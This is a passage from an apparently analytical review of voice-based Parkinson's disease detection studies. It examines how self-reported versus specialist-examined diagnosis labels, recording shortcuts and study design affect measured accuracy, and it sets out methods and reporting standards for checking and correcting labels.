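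The European iPrognosis project used one app for everyone, so data collection differed less between its two groups. Reichmann, Klingelhoefer and Bendig (2023) describe the project in *The use of wearables for the diagnosis and treatment of Parkinson’s disease*. The app ran in the background on the user's own phone and analysed the voice during calls, typing rhythm, hand movements and facial expressions in selfies. Of 2,624 people who consented, 16 percent reported having Parkinson's, and 1,529 agreed to be contacted. Movement disorder specialists examined 112 of these, with extra tests such as smell tests and ultrasound of the substantia nigra.

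The examinations also corrected the controls' labels. One participant who had counted as healthy received a Parkinson's diagnosis during the study.

Reichmann and colleagues report the app's diagnostic accuracy for the examined group and for the 1,529 people who reported their own health. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much of each score's margin over 0.5 was lost in the self-reporting group.

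| What the app analysed | Examined | Self-reporting | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tremor | 0.96 | 0.87 | 20% |
| Typing, for slowness | 0.83 | 0.73 | 30% |
| Typing, for rigidity | 0.87 | 0.75 | 32% |
| Typing, for finger tapping | 0.86 | 0.74 | 33% |
| Facial expression | 0.72 | 0.61 | 50% |
| Voice | 0.68 | 0.58 | 56% |

Every score was lower with self-reported labels, as wrong labels would cause. But if these scores behave like AUCs, independent label errors should remove the same share of the margin from each row, because a mislabeled person is mislabeled for every sensor. The tremor score lost only 20 percent of its margin. The label error rate needed to cause that loss would be slightly above the upper estimate for app volunteers, and it would explain little more than a third of the loss for voice.

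This argument has two weak points. Participants chose which kinds of data to share, so each row covers somewhat different people. Tremor may also be a special case, since people whom doctors wrongly diagnose with Parkinson's often have a tremor. The app would probably flag them too, which would hide some of the damage from wrong labels.

Reichmann and colleagues attribute the weak voice results to background noise and privacy rules. The phone calculated the voice measures itself and never uploaded the sound, so the researchers could not clean it. But these problems affected both groups. They explain why the examined group's 0.68 is low, but not why the self-reporting group scored only 0.58, unless the people who agreed to visit a medical centre also used their phones in quieter places or had more obvious symptoms.

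### Equal numbers, similar ages

In *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech*, Akhaddar, Plantinga and colleagues (2026) made an mPower sample resemble a clinic dataset as closely as they could. They used WavLM, a network that had learned general features of speech from 94,000 hours of audio, and trained a classifier on its output for the held "aaah". They tested the classifier on three selections from mPower and on PC-GITA, each with equal numbers of patients and controls and of men and women.

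| Dataset | Recordings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| mPower, ages not matched | 690 | 69% |
| mPower, ages 50–70 and matched | 452 | 57% |
| mPower, matched to PC-GITA | 100 | 53% |
| PC-GITA | 100 | 53% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. Once the two datasets were the same size and had similar speakers, the clinic diagnoses and the recording room made no difference.

This tie is weak evidence that labels don't matter. Wrong labels shrink a tool's margin over chance, so they can barely lower the score of a tool that is already close to chance. Other methods have done better on PC-GITA. Rahmatallah and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.89 for its held vowel, and the best method in the benchmark by Zhong and colleagues reached 0.74. A method that worked on PC-GITA might have scored differently on the two datasets.

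The drop from 69 to 57 percent within mPower probably reflects age and sample size, since the source of the labels stayed the same. The drop was mostly among women, for whom the F1 score fell from 83 to 61 percent. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct. For men, the model did not do significantly better than chance on any dataset. Akhaddar and colleagues suggest that women's higher pitch may make the signs easier to learn, but their models also did worse when trained on only one sex.

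Their review of earlier work includes a larger study by Adnan and colleagues, from the Rochester group that tested people with sentences on a website. The study covers 1,306 speakers, 392 of them with Parkinson's, and combines the output of three pretrained audio models. Accuracy was 86.9 percent for women and 84.3 percent for men, compared with 70 percent for always answering "no Parkinson's". The review breaks the results down by sex but not by how speakers were diagnosed, so readers cannot tell from it whether the model does better on examined patients.

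### Classifying the silence

A model can use a shortcut in the recording even when a clinician made the diagnosis. Jouaiti and Ma had found that a classifier did not need the speech in depression interviews, and they ran the same test on two Parkinson's datasets. These were NeuroVoz and a set of smartphone recordings from King's College London, in which 16 patients and 21 controls read aloud and talked.

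They used software to find the parts of each recording without speech and joined those parts together. They then trained the same kind of classifier on the full recordings, on the joined silence, and on that silence after a noise filter, and tested each classifier on speakers who were not in its training data. They repeated this with three sets of sound measures. The table gives an average of the F1 scores for patients and controls. Random guessing would give about 0.5.

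| Dataset and sound measures | Full recording | Silence | Silence, noise filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroVoz, 6,373 measures | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| NeuroVoz, 88 measures | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| NeuroVoz, pretrained speech model | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| King's College, 6,373 measures | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| King's College, 88 measures | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| King's College, pretrained speech model | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

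On NeuroVoz, the two sets of calculated measures worked almost as well on silence as on speech, and filtering out the noise brought their scores close to chance. The background sound therefore probably differed between patients and controls, even though, according to the dataset's protocol, everyone used the same equipment under the same conditions. In the King's College data, the classifier mostly depended on the speech. The exception is the 0.87 for filtered silence, but each test group has only seven or eight people, so one speaker can change the score considerably.

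Some of the information in the silence could still come from the disease. Pauses contain breathing, and the software may leave in the quiet end of a word, which could sound different in someone with Parkinson's. Jouaiti and Ma do not identify the source of the cues, and they stress that their results do not mean the speech itself is uninformative.

A shortcut of this kind would widen the gap between clinic and app data. Patients and controls in mPower both recorded themselves at home, so the background varied within each group and was probably harder for a model to exploit. In a clinic dataset, differences in room, season or microphone position between the patients' sessions and the controls' could raise the score for reasons unrelated to voice.

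### What a diagnosis contains that a recording may not

A recording contains little of what a neurologist uses to diagnose Parkinson's. In *Comparison of Speech Tasks in Human Expert and Machine Detection*, Plantinga, Sattari and colleagues (2025) tested how well experts can detect the disease from sound alone. Three neurologists and four speech-language pathologists, all experienced with Parkinson's, listened to 64 clips of up to 30 seconds from the Quebec dataset. The clips were balanced between patients and controls, men and women, and French and English. For each clip, listeners chose "Parkinson's" or "healthy", rated their confidence and gave the main reason for their choice.

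The listeners' F1 score was about 76 percent when they relied on voice quality and about 83 percent when they relied on rhythm and intonation. A model built on Whisper, a speech recognition network, scored 77 and 87 percent on the same clips after training on other speakers from Quebec. It did better than the experts on the youngest speakers, mild cases and women.

These listeners had the same kind of training as the experts who assign such labels, but they could not reliably infer the labels from sound. Many of a voice model's misses on clinic data may therefore be correctly labeled patients whose speech shows few signs of the disease. Nobody re-examined the speakers, so it is unknown how many of the listeners' apparent mistakes were due to wrong labels. The held vowel offers fewer clues than reading aloud. Listeners gave voice quality as the reason 95 percent of the time for the vowel,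 whereas 40 percent of their reasons for reading aloud concerned rhythm and intonation.

Zhong and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a benchmark that tested models instead of listeners. They counted patients as early-stage if they were within five years of diagnosis and no further than stage 2 of the five-stage Hoehn and Yahr scale. Balance is still intact at stage 2. They tested three published methods on 30 such patients and 30 controls from PC-GITA and NeuroVoz. The table shows the AUC of the best method for each task.

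| Task | PC-GITA | NeuroVoz |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating "pa-ta-ka" quickly | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Reading or repeating sentences | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Holding "aaah" | 0.74 | 0.53 |

Every row uses the same labels, so the differences within a column come from the task. Changing the task in PC-GITA raised the AUC by up to 0.17, about three times the largest gain that examining mPower's patients would probably bring.

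Early patients were mostly harder to detect than patients at all stages. One method scored 0.13 lower for early patients on the vowel and 0.11 lower on sentences, while another scored slightly higher for them on the vowel. Milder speech symptoms are an obvious reason, and early diagnoses are also wrong more often, as the autopsy studies show. A clinic dataset of recently diagnosed patients therefore has both milder symptoms and less reliable labels, and its scores do not separate the effects of the two.

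### Scoring the same recordings against both labels

To measure the effect of the labels alone, researchers would have to keep the speakers and recordings constant, as Krause and colleagues did when they regraded a set of eye photographs. For a voice tool, the study would have three steps:

1. Volunteers join through an app, answer a question like mPower's about a professional diagnosis, and record their voices at home.
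2. A movement disorder specialist examines all of them, including the controls, without knowing what the tool concluded.
3. The researchers score one finished model twice on the same recordings, first against the volunteers' answers and then against the specialist's diagnoses.

Only the labels would differ between the two scores. The researchers could also train one model on each kind of label and test both against the specialist's diagnoses, to find out whether self-reported labels are good enough for training.

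Comparing separate datasets is a poor substitute for scoring the same people with both kinds of label, even when the speakers are well matched, because the expected effect is small. Suppose a tool has a true AUC of 0.80, and volunteers' answers are wrong for 10 percent of the people labelled as patients and 1 percent of those labelled as controls. Its measured AUC would be about 0.77. With 100 patients and 100 controls in each of two datasets, the difference between their AUCs has a standard error of about 0.045, so chance could easily hide or reverse the 0.03 gap. Each dataset would need nearly 800 patients and 800 controls for the expected gap to be twice its standard error. Scoring the same people twice avoids most of this problem, because the voices are the same and only some of the labels change.

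Some projects have both self-reported and expert diagnoses for the same people. Myers and colleagues had both for their Fox Insight participants but did not test a voice tool. In iPrognosis, the 112 examined participants had also reported their health status when they joined, but Reichmann and colleagues report the app's accuracy for them only against the specialists' diagnoses. Also scoring the app against the participants' own reports would give a first estimate of how much the choice of label changes its measured accuracy. That estimate would be very uncertain, because the two labels might differ for only a handful of the 112 people.

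mPower combines home recording with self-reported diagnosis. A recent Swedish dataset also uses home recordings, but its patients needed a confirmed diagnosis to take part. Li, Momeni and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features*, analysed recordings that 44 patients and 136 controls made with an app on their own phones. Patients averaged 66 years old and controls 68, so an older voice was not a sign of disease. The researchers kept each speaker's recordings in the same data split and gave less weight to speakers with many recordings, since the number per person ranged from 1 to 981.

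The AUC was 0.77 for the held "aaah", close to the 0.76 that the Extremadura team measured on matched mPower speakers and well above the 0.58 of Rahmatallah's network. The AUC rose to 0.91 with spontaneous speech from the same project. Li and colleagues ran the same type of analysis on NeuroVoz, which was recorded with a headset microphone in a quiet room. They got an AUC of only 0.58 for the held "aaah", but 0.83 for a held "oo" and 0.86 for short repeated sentences. Good scores are therefore possible with ordinary phones and not guaranteed by clinic recordings.

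Li and colleagues do not report who confirmed the Swedish diagnoses or whether anyone examined the controls. The dataset is also limited as evidence about self-report, because people who believed they had Parkinson's but had no confirmed diagnosis could not join as patients, and an examination would change the labels of those people. To measure the errors that self-reported labels introduce, a study has to enroll people based on self-reported diagnoses and examine them afterwards.

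## Ways to check, correct and report labels

Few projects can afford to examine every volunteer, but examining a random sample costs much less. The sample shows how often the labels are wrong, which researchers must know before they can correct a model's score for label errors. It can also serve as a test set for a model trained on self-reports. Filtering out contradictory answers and using training methods that tolerate wrong labels cost even less, but neither shows how accurate the finished tool is.

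### Examining a random sample

Researchers can estimate how many self-reported diagnoses are wrong by having a specialist examine a random sample of the people who reported one. In a large dataset, the precision of this estimate depends almost entirely on the sample size. Kim and colleagues calculated the margin of error, half the width of the 95 percent confidence interval, before they checked the Washington registry.

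| Misdiagnosis rate | Margin with 100 people | Margin with 125 people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±5 points | ±4 points |
| 10% | ±6 points | ±6 points |
| 20% | ±8 points | ±7 points |

If specialists examine 100 people and find ten wrong reports, the true error rate is probably between 4 and 16 percent. The standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100), or 3 percentage points, and the interval extends about twice that far on each side. Narrowing the margin from about 6 points to 3 would take about 385 examinations.

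Undiagnosed disease among controls is too rare to measure with a random sample of 100. If one control in 100 has it, such a sample has a 37 percent chance of containing no cases, and finding none is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 percent. This uncertainty has less effect on the measured AUC. For a tool with a true AUC of 0.90, undiagnosed disease in 3 percent of controls lowers the measured AUC by only 0.012.

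The examinations take time. In Washington, eight specialists examined people at a research clinic or at home, and at least three attended every meeting held to decide a diagnosis. Collecting and reviewing the data on 106 people lasted from January 2011 to October 2013.

The sample also stays random only if the people drawn take part. In Washington, 62 of the 168 people drawn supplied no usable information. If a fifth of those 62 had a wrong diagnosis, the error rate among all 168 would be about 11.5 percent, compared with 6.6 percent among the rest. Kim and colleagues relied on an earlier genetics study for 21 people, and acknowledge that its participants may be more likely to have a correct diagnosis.

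Checking only volunteers underestimates the error rate when people with wrong diagnoses are less willing to be examined. Someone whose doctor has begun to doubt the diagnosis, for instance, has less reason to join a Parkinson's study. Suppose 900 of 1,000 reports are correct, and 60 percent of people with correct reports accept an examination but only 30 percent of the others do. Specialists then examine 540 people with correct reports and 30 with wrong ones, and estimate an error rate of 5.3 percent when the true rate is 10 percent. Inviting 10,000 people would narrow the margin of error but leave the same bias. A random sample of 100 people, followed up persistently, would therefore give a better estimate than 1,000 volunteers.

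### Dropping contradictory records

Rahmatallah and colleagues filtered mPower for contradictory answers, removing patients who took no Parkinson's drugs and controls who did. Such a filter takes almost no extra work, because the data are already in the survey.

Dropping controls who take a dopamine drug does little harm because there are few of them. Some may have Parkinson's, while others may take the drug for a different condition, such as restless legs syndrome. Dropping patients who take no such drug changes the mix of cases, because some of them have a recent, correct diagnosis and have not started treatment.

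In the worked example, 150 of the 1,000 labelled patients do not have the disease. If the filter removes the same shares of correct and wrong labels as restricting the farm study to people on Parkinson's drugs would have done, it removes 83 of the 150 wrong labels but also 110 of the 850 real patients. If the tool flags 60 percent of those 110 untreated patients and 83 percent of the other 740, its true sensitivity is 0.80.

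| Labelled patients used in the test | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.71 |
| Without the 83 wrong labels | 0.76 |
| Without the 83 wrong labels and the 110 untreated patients | 0.78 |

About a third of the improvement comes from the filter removing patients who were hard to detect. Researchers can show this by reporting the score with and without the filter, and how many people it removed from each group.

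### Correcting the score

If researchers know the label error rates, they can run the misclassification formulas backwards. As before, *a* is the share of labelled patients without the disease and *b* is the share of labelled controls with it. The inverted formulas are:

True AUC = (measured AUC − (*a* + *b*)/2) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

True sensitivity = [(1 − *b*)(apparent sensitivity − *a*) + *a*(apparent specificity − *b*)] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

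For example, a voice model might have a measured AUC of 0.75. Specialists examine 100 randomly chosen patients and find ten wrong labels, and the researchers assume that 1 percent of controls have undiagnosed disease. The corrected AUC is (0.75 − 0.055) / 0.89, or 0.78. The share of wrong patient labels, *a*, could be as low as 0.04 or as high as 0.16, so the corrected AUC could be between 0.76 and 0.80, before allowing for chance variation in the measured AUC. The correction also increases that variation by about 12 percent, because it divides by 0.89.

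The formulas fail when the tool and the labels are wrong about the same patients. In the earlier example with diseases similar to Parkinson's, wrong labels raised the measured sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.815. The formula assumes that the tool flags 20 percent of the wrongly labelled patients, but the tool actually flags 90 percent, so the corrected sensitivity is 0.92 instead of 0.80.

The examined sample offers a way round this problem, because researchers can check how the tool scored the people whose labels proved wrong. If *f* is the share of them whom the tool flagged, then:

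True sensitivity = (apparent sensitivity − *a* × *f*) / (1 − *a*)

In the example, this gives (0.815 − 0.15 × 0.9) / 0.85 = 0.80, the correct sensitivity. A sample of 100 patients would contain only about 15 wrong labels, so *f* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.98. Even so, with *a* at 0.15, the corrected sensitivity would stay between 0.79 and 0.84. Researchers who examine a random sample should therefore publish the tool's results for the wrongly labelled people as well as the error rate.

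### Estimating accuracy without a perfect standard

A latent class model estimates the accuracy of several imperfect tests at once, treating true disease status as a hidden variable. Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of the disease.

Two tests sort the people in a population into four groups: positive on both, positive on only the first, positive on only the second, and negative on both. The four shares add up to 1, so each population supplies three independent numbers, and two populations supply six. These six numbers can determine the six unknowns, which are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the share of people with the disease in each population.

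This needs three assumptions. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the two tests must make independent errors given true status. The last two are doubtful for a voice tool and a survey answer. A population with more Parkinson's, such as a clinic's patients, usually also has more advanced cases, which are easier to detect from the voice.

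Shared errors are a worse problem because they make both sources look accurate. If the tool and the survey answers always agreed, the model would estimate both error rates as zero, even if both had wrongly counted the same people with multiple system atrophy as having Parkinson's. Allowing the errors to be correlated within the diseased group and within the healthy group adds two unknowns, for a total of eight, which the six numbers can't determine. Researchers then need outside information, such as a plausible range for a specialist's error rate.

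A third test that works differently, such as the seed amplification assay, would provide more data, but every participant would need a spinal tap, which costs more than the neurological examination the method was meant to replace. Latent class models are more useful for combining tests that a study already has.

### Training on labels that contain errors

Some methods try to find wrong labels in the training data. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021) describe a widely used one in *Confident Learning*. Applied to voice recordings, it has four steps:

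1. Train a model on part of the data and use it to predict the probability of Parkinson's for the rest. Rotate the parts until every person has a prediction from a model that did not train on them.
2. Average the predicted probability of "healthy" over all the labelled controls, and the predicted probability of "Parkinson's" over all the labelled patients.
3. Treat a labelled patient as a suspected error if the model's probability of "healthy" for that person is at least as high as the controls' average. Do the same in reverse for the controls.
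4. Remove the suspected errors and train again.

If the controls' average is 0.70, a labelled patient whom the model considers healthy with a probability of 0.75 is removed.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's true status, which is not true for Parkinson's. It removes many correctly diagnosed patients with normal voices and keeps mislabelled people with multiple system atrophy whose speech resembles Parkinson's speech. It works best on label errors unrelated to the voice, but a model can often overcome those with more recordings alone.

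Cleaning the test set in this way is worse, because it removes cases counted as the model's errors. In the worked example, the tool flags 710 of 1,000 labelled patients. If researchers dropped the 100 patients with the lowest scores as suspected label errors, the measured sensitivity would rise from 0.71 to 0.79, whether or not those patients had Parkinson's.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) avoided this circularity in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* by asking people to check the labels that the method flagged as suspicious in ten public test sets. The reviewers found that only about half were wrong. People can easily check the label on a photograph of an animal, but even experienced clinicians cannot reliably recognise Parkinson's from a recording, so checking a voice label means examining the speaker.

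Having specialists examine only the patients whom the tool missed is not a fair check either, because each label they overturn removes a miss and the measured sensitivity can only rise. In the example with similar diseases, it would rise from 0.815 to 0.83, further from the true value of 0.80. A fair check also has to include a random share of the people on whom the tool and the label agree.

### Self-reports for training, examinations for testing

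Self-reported labels are easy to collect, and their errors do less damage in training than in testing. Researchers can therefore train a model on thousands of self-reports and test it on a smaller group of people examined by experts. This group must resemble the people who will use the tool, and the researchers must not use it to choose between models. If the tool needs a cut-off, they should choose it on a separate set of examined people.

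A small test group gives an imprecise score. With 100 patients and 100 controls, a true AUC of 0.80 would be measured with a margin of error of about 0.06 either way, which is probably larger than the effect of wrong labels among an app's volunteers. Correcting the score from the large self-reported dataset gave a narrower range in the earlier example, 0.76 to 0.80, but that calculation assumes independent errors, an assumption that testing on people examined by specialists avoids. If specialists examine a random sample of the dataset, researchers can report both results, and a large disagreement between them would suggest shared errors.

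Specialists may be too scarce even for this. *Remote Assessment of Parkinson Disease Using Deep Learning on Structured Mouse-Trace Data* (Shahriar Zawad, Tumpa and colleagues, 2026) argues that confirmed labels are often infeasible in low-resource settings, and that a model built elsewhere often needs retraining on local data. It therefore tests whether an even weaker label than a self-reported diagnosis could be useful.

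Researchers recruited 261 people in Hawaii, partly through a Parkinson's association, and asked them to trace a straight line, a wave and a spiral on a website with a computer mouse. Seventy-three reported having Parkinson's, 155 reported not having it, and 33 chose "suspected PD", meaning they thought they might have the disease but had no diagnosis. The researchers trained models on the suspected cases and 60 percent of the controls, then evaluated them on the people who reported Parkinson's and the remaining controls.

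The best model trained on the 33 suspected cases flagged 60 percent of the people who reported Parkinson's and cleared 97 percent of the controls. When the researchers both trained and tested on self-reported Parkinson's, the best model flagged 84 percent and cleared 96 percent. The weaker labels therefore seem to have carried some information, though there were far fewer suspected cases to train on.

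Part of the success may come from shortcuts. Only 36 percent of the controls were 60 or older, compared with 67 percent of the people reporting Parkinson's and 82 percent of the suspected cases. The groups also used different computers. A rule that flagged everyone who did not use Windows would have caught 40 percent of the people reporting Parkinson's and cleared 94 percent of the controls. The model could have picked up differences between computers because the researchers drew each trace on an image with the dimensions of the participant's screen, and screen size influenced the best model's predictions relatively strongly.

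No clinician examined anyone in the study by Shahriar Zawad and colleagues, so it tested whether one kind of self-report predicts another. They acknowledge this, call the work a feasibility study, and suggest training future models first on weak labels and then on clinical ones.

Their argument is a good reason to train on weak labels but a weaker reason to test on them. Training may take thousands of people, but a useful test group could have about 200, whom specialists could examine by video, as in Fox Trial Finder. Even 200 examinations would be a burden in a country with a handful of neurologists, but self-reported labels are probably also least reliable there. If no specialist is available, the study can still report how well the tool predicts a reported diagnosis, without claiming that it detects the disease.

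### What the reporting and appraisal standards ask

*Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that reviewers often confuse: whether researchers reported enough for a reader to understand what they did, and whether the design could have distorted the result. Researchers can describe the self-reported labels in a voice study perfectly and still get a biased score.

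STARD-AI extends STARD 2015, a guideline for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies, to studies that use artificial intelligence. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed it with more than 240 experts and other stakeholders and present it in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. The left column of the next table paraphrases items from *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, and the right column applies them to a voice study with self-reported labels.

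| What researchers should report | In a self-report voice study |
|---|---|
| Who annotated the data, with what experience, and how | Participants, in a survey |
| The reference standard, in enough detail to replicate it | The exact question and the possible answers |
| Why they chose it, if alternatives exist | The cost of examinations |
| Whether those who applied the reference standard knew the tool's results | Whether participants answered before seeing a score |
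| How they handled unclear or missing results | People who skipped the question or contradicted themselves |
| Other diagnoses among people without the disease | Controls with essential tremor or a voice disorder |
| The time and any treatment between the test and the reference standard | Years since diagnosis, and whether anyone updated the label |

The three items on how researchers define and justify the reference standard come from the 2015 version. *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol mapped to the new guideline, lists 14 of the 40 items as new and four as revised.

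TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a reporting guideline for models that predict a diagnosis or a future illness. Its term for the label is "outcome". Researchers should define the outcome and explain how and when they assessed it and why they chose it. They should also state whether they used the same method across sociodemographic groups. Researchers who ask everyone the same question can report that they did, although the answers may be less accurate among people with little schooling or poor access to specialists. If the assessment requires judgement, as a neurological examination does, researchers should describe the assessors' qualifications.

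Reviewers use QUADAS to judge the risk of bias in diagnostic accuracy studies. Its third version appeared in February 2026, according to the University of Bristol. In the previous version's "Reference standard" domain, reviewers judged whether the reference standard was likely to classify people correctly and whether its assessors were unaware of the test result. The third version replaces this domain with one called "Target condition".

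Reviewers using QUADAS-3 must now describe an ideal trial for their question before they judge any study. For a Parkinson's screening tool, researchers in that trial might record people with no diagnosis, have specialists examine all of them, and follow them for years. Compared with that trial, mPower's labels raise a concern about bias, and its already diagnosed patients raise a concern about whether the study fits the question (applicability).

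Reviewers also judge each accuracy estimate separately, so a voice study that reported one AUC against survey answers and another against examinations could receive two different ratings. PROBAST+AI, the 2025 update of a similar tool for prediction models, separates model development from evaluation, which suits studies that train on one kind of label and test on another. Kachmar and colleagues found no final version of QUADAS-AI, a planned tool for AI studies, by the end of September 2026.

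### How well voice studies comply

*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* is the closest thing to an audit of these labels. It assessed 264 Parkinson's studies published since 2020, of which 44 used voice or speech. Only 17 percent named the diagnostic criteria behind their labels, and another 22 percent described a clinical diagnosis without naming criteria. The remaining 61 percent did not state how the diagnosis was made, and many of those used public collections that do not document their labels. Because of such gaps, the reviewers could not judge the risk of bias from the outcome in 81 percent of the studies.

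The review does not give these figures for voice studies alone, and its sample favoured frequently cited work. Its rules also favoured undocumented labels over openly weak ones, because the reviewers excluded studies known to rely on self-report alone but kept studies of public datasets that gave no information on this.

Ratings also depend on how reviewers apply the tools. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* used an adapted version of PROBAST and rated no study at low risk of bias, even after the reviewers stopped counting the lack of an external test set against a study. *Applications of machine learning for computer-aided diagnosis of Parkinson's disease* (2025) used the standard version on its own set of studies and rated 28 at low risk, but most at high or unclear risk.

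Sedigh Malekroodi, Lee and Yi (2025), in *Voice-Based Detection of Parkinson's Disease Using Machine and Deep Learning Approaches*, reviewed 69 voice studies but did not formally assess their risk of bias. They considered the conventional tools inapplicable because the studies concerned diagnosis rather than treatment, although QUADAS exists for diagnostic studies and PROBAST covers diagnostic models. Better documentation would help most for the few datasets that many studies share. PC-GITA appeared in 19 of the 69 studies and a Turkish collection of 252 speakers in 15. If the owners of those two datasets published who diagnosed each patient, by which criteria and how long after the first symptoms, and whether anyone examined the controls, later studies could report these details without collecting new data.
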